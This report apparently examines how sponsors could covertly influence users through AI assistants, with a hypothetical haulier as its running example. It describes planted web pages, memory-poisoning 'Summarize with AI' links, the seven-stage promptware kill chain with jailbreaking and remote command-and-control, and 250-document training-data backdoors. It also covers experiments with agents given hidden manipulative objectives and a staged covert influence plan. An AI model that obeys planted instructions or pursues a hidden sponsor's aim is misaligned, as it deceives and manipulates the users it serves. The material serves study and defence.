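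The next morning, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI Overview at the top of Google's search results all repeated the false claim. The AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards for the midterm elections the month before.

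Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's analysis, argues that a chatbot gives such a story "the authority of an answer rather than a post". She also says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was aiming at AI tools or merely benefited from them. None of these accounts includes the number of people who received the false answer. Many who asked had probably heard the accusation already, so the tools may have done more to confirm the story than to spread it.

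#### Intent and price

Leaked documents give better evidence of intent than the Pravda network does. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes 73 files that Bloomberg reviewed in June 2026. They came from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm, and set out a "Project 2026" to build Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks that search engines and AI systems would treat as reliable. A month earlier, Deutschlandfunk's *Russland will Propaganda über KI-Plattformen streuen* (2026) had reported on leaked plans for a fake German-language Wikipedia, which already had more than 200,000 pages. Such plans don't prove success, and Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

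Researchers working on a Chinese state television investigation used a marketing tool to flood the web with fake reviews of the Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that did not exist. Chatbots were recommending it within hours, and some still did so a day after the programme exposed the fraud. The Cipher Brief reports that tools of this kind cost between about $520 and $4,765 for three months. However, an imaginary product is the easiest target, because there are no honest reviews to contradict the fake ones.

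### False entries in the assistant's memory

A planted page loses its influence when the assistant finds better ones, but an entry in the assistant's persistent memory can affect later conversations without any search. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were already trying to write such entries into other people's assistants.

The method starts with a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's web page, a link that opens the reader's assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary of the page, as the reader expects, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, it will treat it as the reader's own preference from then on.

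In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance director clicks such a button on a blog post. Weeks later, the director asks the assistant to compare cloud computing suppliers. It strongly recommends the company behind the button, and the director's firm signs a contract worth millions.

The evidence is weaker for each later step of the attack. Microsoft's researchers found real links with these instructions in email traffic. They demonstrated the storage step with a fictional website, which then appeared in an assistant's list of memories. They did not document an assistant giving a slanted recommendation to a real user.

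Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free code and website plugins had made the buttons easy to add. The researchers counted attempts, and Microsoft says that success varied by assistant and changed over time as the assistants' protections improved. In several cases, the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. However, they looked only at links that passed through email, so they would have missed buttons that people found on websites.

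A political sponsor could use the same method. Another of Microsoft's hypothetical examples is an assistant that has stored one outlet as "the most reliable news source" and takes its headlines and framing from it. Suppose the haulier clicked a summary button on an article by a group that lobbies against the sanctions, and the button planted a similar entry about the group. Her morning briefing might begin to favour the group's material without her or the app's developer knowing. She could find the entry in the app's stored memories, but only if something prompted her to check them.

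### What persistence and remote updating add

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, describe attacks that go well beyond one stored sentence. They use "promptware" for prompts that behave like malicious software, and they divide an attack into seven stages:

1. Initial access: the attacker gets instructions into the material the assistant reads.
2. Privilege escalation: the instructions get round the model's refusals, which is often called jailbreaking.
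3. Reconnaissance: the instructions make the assistant reveal what data and tools it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive into later sessions.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends new instructions from a distance.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other programs, devices or users.
7. Actions on objective: the assistant does what the attacker wanted, such as sending out private files.

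An influence operation could skip some of these stages. A model may refuse to help steal a password, but asking it to prefer one newspaper to another is a normal request. Brodt and colleagues note that initial access may be enough when the instructions are for something the model would do anyway. The weakness that allows initial access is hard to remove, because a model processes instructions and documents as one stream of text. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay by the same four researchers, says that current technology cannot fix this weakness and that defenders should focus on breaking the later stages.

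Instructions can persist in an email, a shared document or a calendar invitation, where they act only when the assistant retrieves that item, or in the assistant's own memory, where they can influence every conversation. A slanted instruction in an old email would reach the haulier only when one of her questions led the app back to it, while the same instruction in memory could affect her briefing every morning.

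An attacker can also change the instructions remotely after planting them. In October 2024 a security researcher demonstrated this with a web page that made ChatGPT store an instruction in its memory to keep checking a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for new commands. The attacker could then redirect the chatbot without approaching the user again. This works only if the instructions persist and the assistant can fetch material from the internet.

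A political sponsor would gain a good deal from being able to send an assistant new instructions, since a stored note to trust a certain outlet can't change in response to events. The sponsor might wait until a campaign began, drop an argument that wasn't working and stop after the vote. The AiFrame operators had similar control when they loaded their extension's interface from their own server. Sending updates also makes discovery more likely, because the assistant has to keep contacting the same address, which leaves a trail. Taking down the page at that address would cut off every affected assistant at once.

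Remote updating is still rare. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, many of them researchers' demonstrations, and recorded it in only two. Longer attacks have become common. At least 21 of the 36 went through four or more stages, according to the paper's abstract. Its introduction gives the figure as at least 15, but its case-by-case listing supports the higher number. The usual aims were to steal data or run the attacker's code. None was an attempt to change a user's political opinions, though in one demonstration hidden text on a web page altered the answers of ChatGPT's search feature.

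### Poisoned training data

Much of the text that developers train language models on comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. A sponsor could put documents online in the hope that a developer collects them. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. One earlier experiment poisoned 0.1% of the data, which would be 260 million tokens (word fragments) for a model trained on 260 billion.

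Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the share of training data that is poisoned hardly affects whether an attack works. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

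The behaviour they implanted was simple. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. After training, the models produced gibberish when a prompt ended with the trigger phrase and wrote normally otherwise. They did not acquire a belief, a preference or a false fact. Some news coverage misses this. Centrum.cz, for example, says 250 documents are enough to get information into a model.

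Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other behaviours. One model switched from English to German after a trigger, and others, poisoned at a later stage of training, complied with harmful requests they would normally refuse. The language switch gradually weakened as the model trained on more clean text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether behaviour planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, or whether complicated behaviour needs more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model they tested was much smaller than today's leading ones. It concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a leading model.

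#### Why a political slant is harder to plant

A model can learn to associate a meaningless trigger phrase with gibberish because nothing else in its training data contradicts the association. Slanting its answers about trade sanctions would be harder, because 250 slanted articles would have to outweigh the thousands of honest ones the model was also trained on. The slant would also have to appear however a user phrased the question, in answers that were fluent, mostly accurate and different each time. It would then have to survive training that teaches the model to treat political subjects evenly.

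Lamerton and Roger needed far more examples to train a model to be conditionally loyal to a politician than to train it to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase. They also chose all the examples and ran the training themselves, which an outsider could not do.

Souly and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that suggests a cruder slant is possible. In it, 100 poisoned examples were enough to give chosen words and phrases negative associations in an older model. If the chosen phrase were "trade sanctions", the effect might resemble the haulier's slant. But those examples went into a smaller, later set of training data, which outsiders would find harder to reach than the open web.

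NPR describes a study in *Nature* which found that models described China's government and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. The pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. The researchers think state control of the press shaped what the models learned. If so, training data can give a model a political slant, but the known example involved a whole country's media output over many years.

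### Cost, precision, duration and traceability

| | Planted web pages | Poisoned memory | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Hundreds or thousands of dollars for an obscure subject; far more for a network of sites | Very low: a link and free code | 250 documents for a simple trigger in the laboratory; unknown for a political slant |
| Precision | Anyone who asks about the subject, often in one language | The individual users who click the link or open the document | Potentially every user of the model |
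| Duration | Hours to months, until reliable coverage appears or the search stops returning the page | Until the user or the company removes the entry | Potentially until developers retrain or replace the model |
| Traceability | High: the pages are public and assistants often cite them | Medium: the entry usually names whoever benefits, but only the user is likely to see it | Low: someone has to connect a slant to a few documents among millions |

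A foreign government that wanted to weaken support for sanctions before an autumn vote would probably start with web pages. They are cheap and can appear within days, and the government can check the results by asking public chatbots the questions voters would ask. Memory poisoning would suit a smaller target, such as the staff of a few undecided members of parliament, because the government can email them the link. But each target has to click it, the assistant has to accept the instruction, and the government normally cannot see whether it did.

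Planting documents in training data is a poor choice for a campaign with a deadline. The sponsor would have to publish the documents before a developer collected its data, without knowing when that would be, whether a filter would remove them or which products would use the model. Souly and colleagues also point out that the attacker has to choose the documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. The method makes more sense for a state that wants lasting favourable treatment and can wait years for it.

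## Where an assistant can influence its user

A sponsor who controls an assistant can reach its user only through the work the assistant does for her. That work is half of the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can enter a system or act through it. The haulier's app does six kinds of work, which differ in the information the app gets about her and in how she can check the work.

| Function | What the agent sees | What it could tilt without stating a falsehood | What the user could check |
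|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and ordering | Her question, all the results, and what she usually opens | Which items she gets, their order, and how favourably it describes each | The same search somewhere else |
| Summarising and explaining | The full source | Which points survive, which comes first, and which values it appeals to | The original, if there is one and she opens it |
| Drafting | Her half-written text, the recipient, and earlier letters | Which argument it suggests next | Every word before she sends it |
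| Advising | Her needs, budget, worries and past decisions | Which options get praise and which get caveats | A second opinion |
| Keeping company | Her moods, quarrels and loneliness | Which feelings and plans it encourages | A friend's view, if she tells a friend |
| Acting for her | Her mail, accounts and calendar, and every option along the way | Which supplier or source it picks, and what it does promptly or puts off | Receipts and sent mail |

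### Choosing and ordering

When the haulier asks for a new fuel card, the agent decides where each card appears in the list and what to say about it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested the effects of position and description separately. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

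| Promotion of the sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranks them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that shows them first and describes them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

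The last column gives the share of sponsored books among those a participant named as promoted. Participants who noticed no bias count as zero.

The order in which the books appeared had little effect on users' choices, but the way the chatbot described them had a large effect. The persuading chatbots praised the sponsored books almost every time, but users were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics. The models often embellished but seldom invented facts outright, and a user has little to object to in a dull but accurate description of a book she might have liked.

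In the experiment, hiding the persuasion reduced the chatbot's success by about a third, but it also roughly halved participants' accuracy in identifying the sponsored books. Nearly twice as many people still chose a sponsored book with this covert chatbot as with the search engine.

Telling participants which books had sponsors undid only part of the effect. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and about a third kept the book. In the groups with a persuading chatbot, that share fell by about five percentage points after they were told.

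Choosing a novel is an easy decision to influence, since many readers would be happy with any of several. People's views on trade sanctions are probably harder to change. However, none of the five conditions involved leaving out an option, which an app does every morning when it picks two stories from forty.

The nearest political evidence on ordering comes from social media. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used a browser extension that caught each batch of 35 posts before X displayed it, picked out the political ones and re-ranked them. This altered affective polarisation, or how coldly people feel towards the other party.

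In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) built an extension that could also add posts, and that worked on Facebook and Reddit as well as X. Participants had agreed to take part, and the aim was to reduce polarisation, but a sponsor could use the same technique to increase it. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension between July and September 2024, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 5,294 still had it on 10 January. A sponsor who needs months of access would have to offer something people want to keep.

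The haulier could repeat her search with another tool, but a different list would be little evidence that the first was slanted, because two honest tools can differ about as much. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search engines return fewer sources than ordinary ones, and that 37% of the web domains in their results do not appear in the ordinary results.

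### Summarising and explaining

Every summary leaves things out, so an omission is not suspicious in itself. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had no summary. People's attitudes moved towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect, though it came from a single page.

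The summaries that stressed harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top slightly increased its effect on attitudes. People who trusted AI more were generally easier to influence.

A model's slant can affect opinions even when nobody has asked it to persuade. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) used AI accounts of two twentieth-century events, including the Seattle general strike of 1919. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell says accurate answers to plain factual questions shifted opinions, though the effects were modest. The study involved no sponsor, but its result supports the worry about an accurate yet slanted briefing like the haulier's.

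Ordinary summarising tools may well make the news less slanted. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries by Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser of 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets of the left, centre and right. The summaries were broadly accurate, and less politically biased and less negative than the articles.

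When a browser summarises an article that the user has open, she or an auditor can compare the summary with the article. A morning briefing drawn from dozens of sources is much harder to check, because the user would have to find and read the stories that the app left out.

#### Framing the same facts

An assistant can also slant an explanation by choosing which of the user's values to appeal to. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou et al., 2025) had 336 Americans discuss the defence budget with one of three chatbots. All three used the same accurate facts. One argued for spending less and one for spending more, both by appealing to careful use of public money, while the third stayed neutral. Participants rated their preferred level of spending on an eight-point scale before and after at least six exchanges.

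Ratings rose by 0.18 points with the chatbot that favoured more spending. They fell by 0.44 with the one that favoured cuts and by 0.25 with the neutral one. Only the pro-spending chatbot had a significantly different effect from the neutral one. Wise and colleagues conclude that framing alone is enough to change people's preferences. However, they instructed both slanted chatbots to convince the user, so the study measured the combined effect of framing and deliberate persuasion.

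It also reports, on weak evidence, a backfire effect in which people move away from the chatbot's position. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts, 12 ended up wanting more spending, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral one. The paper also describes over half of the liberals as resisting the chatbot that favoured more spending, but its breakdown shows that 52% did not change their rating and only 11% lowered it. Of the liberals who talked to the neutral chatbot, 13% lowered theirs.

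Some people probably hold their views more firmly when an assistant argues against their values. An embedded agent that remembers its user's values could avoid provoking this reaction better than the chatbots in the study.

### Drafting in the user's voice

The best experimental evidence suggests that users get little protection from reading every word of an assistant's draft before it goes out, though that check makes drafting look like the safest function. The evidence comes from *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The paper reports two preregistered experiments on AI autocomplete, with 2,582 people in all.

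In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. One group wrote without help. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed, all in favour of testing, and could accept each one by pressing a key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without further help.

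In a survey afterwards, the people with autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. The autocomplete also had more effect than the list of arguments.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The suggestions leaned left on some topics and right on others. Participants had given their opinions weeks earlier, so the experiment could directly measure how far those opinions shifted. Again the participants' opinions moved towards the AI's position, while the control group's did not.

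The suggestions were blunt. In one example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the AI continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it is a cruel and unusual punishment. Yet about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

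Participants in the second experiment who were warned about the bias, either before they started writing or immediately afterwards, shifted as much as those who had no warning. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

This casts doubt on the idea that people can allow for an influence once they know about it. The warnings said that the tool was biased but could not name a beneficiary, because the experiment had no sponsor. The haulier might react more strongly to learning that a foreign trade ministry had written her suggestions than to a general notice about bias, but the experiment doesn't show whether she would.

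#### Why writing might change the writer's mind

Williams-Ceci offered Dolan three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written, infer their opinion from it, or find the AI's arguments easier to recall when they take the survey. The first two depend on the biased view appearing in the essay, which would explain why autocomplete had more effect than the list.

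However, about 30% of the autocomplete group in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, and they shifted too. They may have put the same points in their own words, or reading the suggestions may have been enough. The comparison is also imperfect, because these people chose to refuse the suggestions and may have differed from the others to begin with.

The researchers measured opinions only shortly after the writing task, so the results do not show how long the shift lasts. Naaman told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help. The haulier could do the same with a letter about sanctions, but she is less likely to do so with one about road tolls, where her app slipped in its paragraph.

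### Giving advice

People who ask for advice usually describe their needs and often their weak points. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested how an adviser with a hidden objective could use this. Their 233 participants each worked through three hypothetical problems, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. For a purchase, the harmful options were a suspiciously cheap product with few or no reviews, one that was over budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription.

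Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the agents ran on GPT-4o and had a profile of the participant's personality. They came in three versions:

- The neutral agent had instructions to give unbiased help that served the user.
- The manipulative agent had a secret target, one of the harmful options. Its instructions promised it 100 points if the user chose the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one.
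- The strategy-enhanced agent had the same target and points, plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, such as false urgency and guilt.

In the purchase problems, people shifted to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the neutral agent, 61.4% with the manipulative agent and 59.6% with the strategy-enhanced agent. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two, but the main text and the detailed results both give the lower figures.) In the emotional problems, the rates were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. These rates include shifts from one harmful option to another, which partly explains why the neutral agent's rates are not lower.

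The hidden agents also made people less likely to improve their choices. Participants moved towards the good option in 31.7% of the purchase cases with the neutral agent, and in about 5% with either of the two hidden agents.

#### Why the extra tactics added so little

The list of tactics was probably redundant. The manipulative agent already had a clear goal, a profile of the user and instructions to reason about what the user believed, wanted and felt before choosing a strategy. Large language models are also trained on a great deal of sales talk and can produce flattery or urgency without a list. The experiment therefore compared two agents that were both equipped to manipulate, one of which also had the list.

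The handbook may also have made the agent's tactics more obvious. Nobody who discussed purchases with the neutral agent mentioned signs of a hidden motive, but 13.2% did with the manipulative agent and 28.9% with the strategy-enhanced agent. With 38 people in each group, the difference between the last two could be chance. The groups were also too small to rule out a difference of several percentage points in how well those two agents worked.

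This means a sponsor doesn't need an expert in persuasion, since a sentence or two in a system prompt stating the goal might be enough. The result is less informative about a sponsor who sticks to the truth. These agents weren't required to be honest, and the strategy-enhanced one made up information in 3.9% of its replies about purchases. Far more often, though, it created pleasant associations with its target or drew attention away from drawbacks, and an agent can do both with true statements.

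The participants were also choosing products for an imaginary person, and the products had no brand names. Someone spending her own money has more reason to look for reviews or ask a friend. But she will do that only if she suspects she needs a second opinion, and most participants found even the manipulative agents helpful.

### Keeping company

A companion app learns about its users' moods, quarrels and loneliness, often late at night when they are alone. It could influence them without making any factual claim. Suppose the haulier tells her app about a row with her brother, who supports the sanctions. The app could sympathise warmly when she calls him naive, and less warmly when she wonders whether he has a point. She has almost no way to check for this, because there is no standard for how much sympathy the app should show, and asking someone else would mean showing them a private conversation.

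The emotional half of the Sabour experiment comes closest to this. Its harmful options were poor ways of coping: withdrawing, venting without reflection, or blaming oneself. Fewer people shifted to these than to the harmful purchases, which may mean that people rely more on their own judgment about feelings. But fewer noticed anything wrong than in the purchasing half. Between 8% and 10% of those with a manipulative agent mentioned signs of influence, not significantly more than the 2.6% with the neutral agent.

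Sabour and colleagues tested advice about feelings, not companionship. Participants played someone in a written scenario and talked to an agent they had just met. For good ethical reasons, the study excluded people with mental or physical illnesses, some of whom may depend on a companion more than most. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that an agent could encourage a user to withdraw from other people so that she comes to depend on it or pays for a subscription. A direct test would have to give a hidden objective to a companion that people already knew and trusted, which would be hard to justify to an ethics board. The idea that long companionship makes a hidden objective more effective is therefore conjecture on this evidence.

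### Acting for the user

An agent can serve a sponsor through the errands it runs without changing the user's mind, just as it can by adding a paragraph to her letter. The haulier might ask her assistant to renew her memberships, book a speaker for a drivers' meeting and sign her up for two industry newsletters. The assistant could renew her membership of the exporters' lobby group at once but delay renewing another until the discount had expired. It could also choose a speaker and newsletters that oppose the sanctions. She would see a receipt for each errand but not the options the agent passed over. If she asked for a list of those options, the same agent would write it and could leave some out.

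Agents already have preferences that no one instructed them to have. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found that agents searching the web for items on a user's behalf favoured some sources over others, even among items that met the request equally well. To isolate the effect of the source's name, the researchers swapped the displayed source and left the content unchanged. The paper also cites Blankenstein and colleagues, who found that agents choosing between equivalent software tools were biased by who provided a tool and where it appeared in the list.

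These preferences could help a sponsor in two ways. A sponsor with no control over the agent might get chosen more often by appearing under a name or in a position that the agent favours. A sponsor who controls the agent could also hide a deliberate preference among the accidental ones, since an auditor who finds that an agent favours one supplier cannot tell from that alone whether anyone arranged it.

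Both studies measured what the agents chose, and neither gave an agent a hidden political aim or tracked the effects on its user. An agent that makes biased purchases could plausibly also carry out an influence operation through the errands it runs, but these experiments do not test that.

### Do helpful machines slip past people's guard?

In most of these experiments, people did not notice the influence. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) proposes a single explanation, starting from the theory of epistemic vigilance (Sperber et al., 2010). According to this theory, people watch for reasons to doubt what they are told, such as hesitation, ignorance or a motive to mislead, and provisionally accept it if they find none.

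Maynard argues that AI systems give people few of these reasons. In a human, a fluent answer on a difficult subject usually takes knowledge, and patient help takes effort and goodwill. A language model produces both with almost no effort. He calls fluency and helpfulness in a model "honest non-signals" because they are real but do not indicate the knowledge, effort or goodwill that they would in a person. He adds that users may ask an assistant to do the doubting for them, such as judging whether a source is trustworthy, and that training rewards models for agreeing with the user.

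Maynard writes about assistants that are meant to be helpful and explicitly sets aside deliberate manipulation. An ordinary assistant seems to have no stake in the user's opinion, and in his account the model itself has none. That impression is false for an embedded agent with a hidden sponsor, because the sponsor does have a stake. If people do relax because an assistant appears disinterested, a sponsor would benefit from trust that honest assistants had built up.

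He also says that nobody has tested the hypothesis directly. The experiments on hidden influence offer an indirect test, and their results are mixed.

Some findings fit Maynard's account. Participants described one-sided suggestions as balanced and manipulative advisers as helpful. In the study by Xu and colleagues, summaries that stressed benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic, as Maynard would predict, but knowledge did not similarly protect people against summaries that stressed harms.

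The results on warnings are harder to interpret. Maynard expects people to become more vigilant when warned that an AI may mislead them. Yet warnings made no difference in the autocomplete experiments. In the book experiment, a warning and labels roughly doubled participants' accuracy in identifying sponsored books but did not significantly reduce how often they chose one. People can apparently be more alert and still be influenced. In the same paper, Maynard also cites research showing that fluent statements seem truer even after an explicit warning. His hypothesis is therefore hard to refute, because it can accommodate both successful and failed warnings.

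Wise and colleagues describe an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased models changed people's opinions and budget choices, and knowing more about AI gave only weak protection. This counts against an objection that The Transmitter raises in a commentary on the autocomplete study, that the participants may just not have understood the technology. Maynard suggests that sophisticated users may even be more vulnerable, because they use AI more and trust themselves to spot its mistakes. He labels this as speculation and says the same experience could equally make them better judges.

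The main difficulty is that the hypothesis compares machines with human speakers, and most of these experiments had no human speaker. The results may be due to fluency and apparent goodwill, or to ordinary persuasion. A journalist's one-sided summary can also change minds, and so might a colleague who keeps suggesting the next sentence. Maynard points to a large study of open political persuasion in which, by his account, AI messages changed attitudes more than human ones did. Wise and colleagues report that the most persuasive models in that study gave the most information, which suggests that the content explains much of the effect.

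In the book experiment, placing sponsored books first did not work significantly better in the chatbot than in the search engine. This is a further reason to doubt that a friendly, fluent conversation is enough to lower people's guard, but a weak one, because the chatbot described every book neutrally and so gave people no slanted descriptions to guard against.

Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) comes closer to the comparison Maynard needs. People judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI that had learned a bias. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. According to Wise and colleagues, the influence also depended on whether people thought they were dealing with an AI or a human. But judging faces is very different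 from forming a view on sanctions. A proper test would give people the same slanted help from an assistant and from a human colleague, and measure whether they questioned the colleague more.

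## Whether small effects add up over months

Most experiments on hidden influence lasted less than an hour and measured people's opinions straight afterwards. The haulier, however, uses her app every morning, and its owner has until the autumn vote to influence her. An assistant that hardly affects her in a day could shift her views a long way in a year if the weekly effects add up, but the extra months would gain the sponsor very little if each effect fades before the next.

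In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that a long series of conversations can subtly shift a user's perspective, and that persuasion spread across sessions is harder to detect than manipulation within one session, which is what most tests look for. They propose ways to measure such shifts and call for records of conversations that run for months, but theirs is a position paper and doesn't report an experiment of its own.

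### The likely course of an operation

No public case shows an embedded agent running a political operation over months. The stages below are a hypothesis about what a competent sponsor would do. They resemble the textbook account of how an intelligence officer recruits a spy, in which the officer spots a useful person, assesses them, develops the relationship, asks them to spy and then handles them.

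| Stage | What the haulier's app would do | Closest stage in recruiting a spy |
|---|---|---|
| Be useful | Give her good briefings and drafts, with no slant, until she relies on them | Spotting and first contact |
| Learn the user | Record what she cares about, whom she trusts and which stories she opens | Assessment |
| Tilt a little | Move stories about the cost of sanctions nearer the top | Development |
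| Observe | Note which of these she opens, and which suggested sentences she keeps | Development |
| Adjust | Drop arguments about diplomacy and use more about small firms | Development |
| Ask for an act | Shortly before the vote, offer to draft a letter to her member of parliament or to share an article | The approach and the first task |

The early stages have the most support. Strangers have already gotten working AI tools installed in hundreds of thousands of browsers, and people tell such tools a lot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), participants in a four-week trial rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average. The observing and adjusting stages are conjecture. An agent would have to work out from weeks of clicks and edits what was changing one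 person's mind, and the chatbot trials that ran for weeks did not give their models that task.

In the opinion piece *What spy recruitment theory tells us about the risk of conversational AI*, security analyst Kremidas-Courtney (2026) argues that commercial chatbots already have a case officer's skills. According to the article, CIA training moved in 2013 from a model based on money, ideology, compromise and ego to psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of persuasion. One of these is commitment, the principle that a person who has agreed to something small finds it harder to refuse something larger. A human officer works one relationship at a time, and Kremidas-Courtney thinks the main danger is that chatbots don't have this limit. But the persuasion experiments in the article measured opinions and donations after a conversation, not recruitment.

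Influencing the haulier through her app differs from recruiting a spy because she never agrees to work for anybody. A spy normally knows that he has agreed to, and asking him is dangerous because he can refuse and report it. The haulier's app offers to draft a letter, as it has done many times before, and she has no reason to see this offer as different.

An officer also has leverage over a recruit, such as pay or the threat of exposure, but the haulier can delete her app whenever she likes. Officers seek out a few well-placed people, whereas the app reaches whoever installs it. The operation is worth running only if small effects on many people matter, so the size of those effects is important.

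### How much one conversation can change

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, has led three large studies of open persuasion, in which a chatbot argues for one side of an issue. This is much more forceful than a slanted briefing, so the studies are mainly a guide to what current models can do when persuasion is the whole task.

The first study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), varied models and their instructions to find out what made them more persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Across the conditions, the average effect was 9.4 points compared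 with a control group.

| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| For openly available models, a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
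| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

A sponsor would therefore gain more from how it trained and instructed a model than from renting the largest one. The reply-picking method raised a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

The amount of information in a conversation explained much of the difference between conditions. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A sponsor that wants to avoid being caught in a lie may therefore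 lose little persuasive power by sticking to true statements.

The second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with ordinary survey participants, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000, and the debaters had about eight paid hours to research the issues. The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for the ordinary participants, 6.9 for the canvassers, 7.2 for the tournament winners and 8.3 for the debaters. After coaching from the AI that had outperformed them, the debaters shifted opinions by 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

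The models' advantage came largely from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. That limit matters for an embedded agent because a briefing with one slanted story cannot deliver the roughly 37 factual claims that the unrestricted models made in each conversation.

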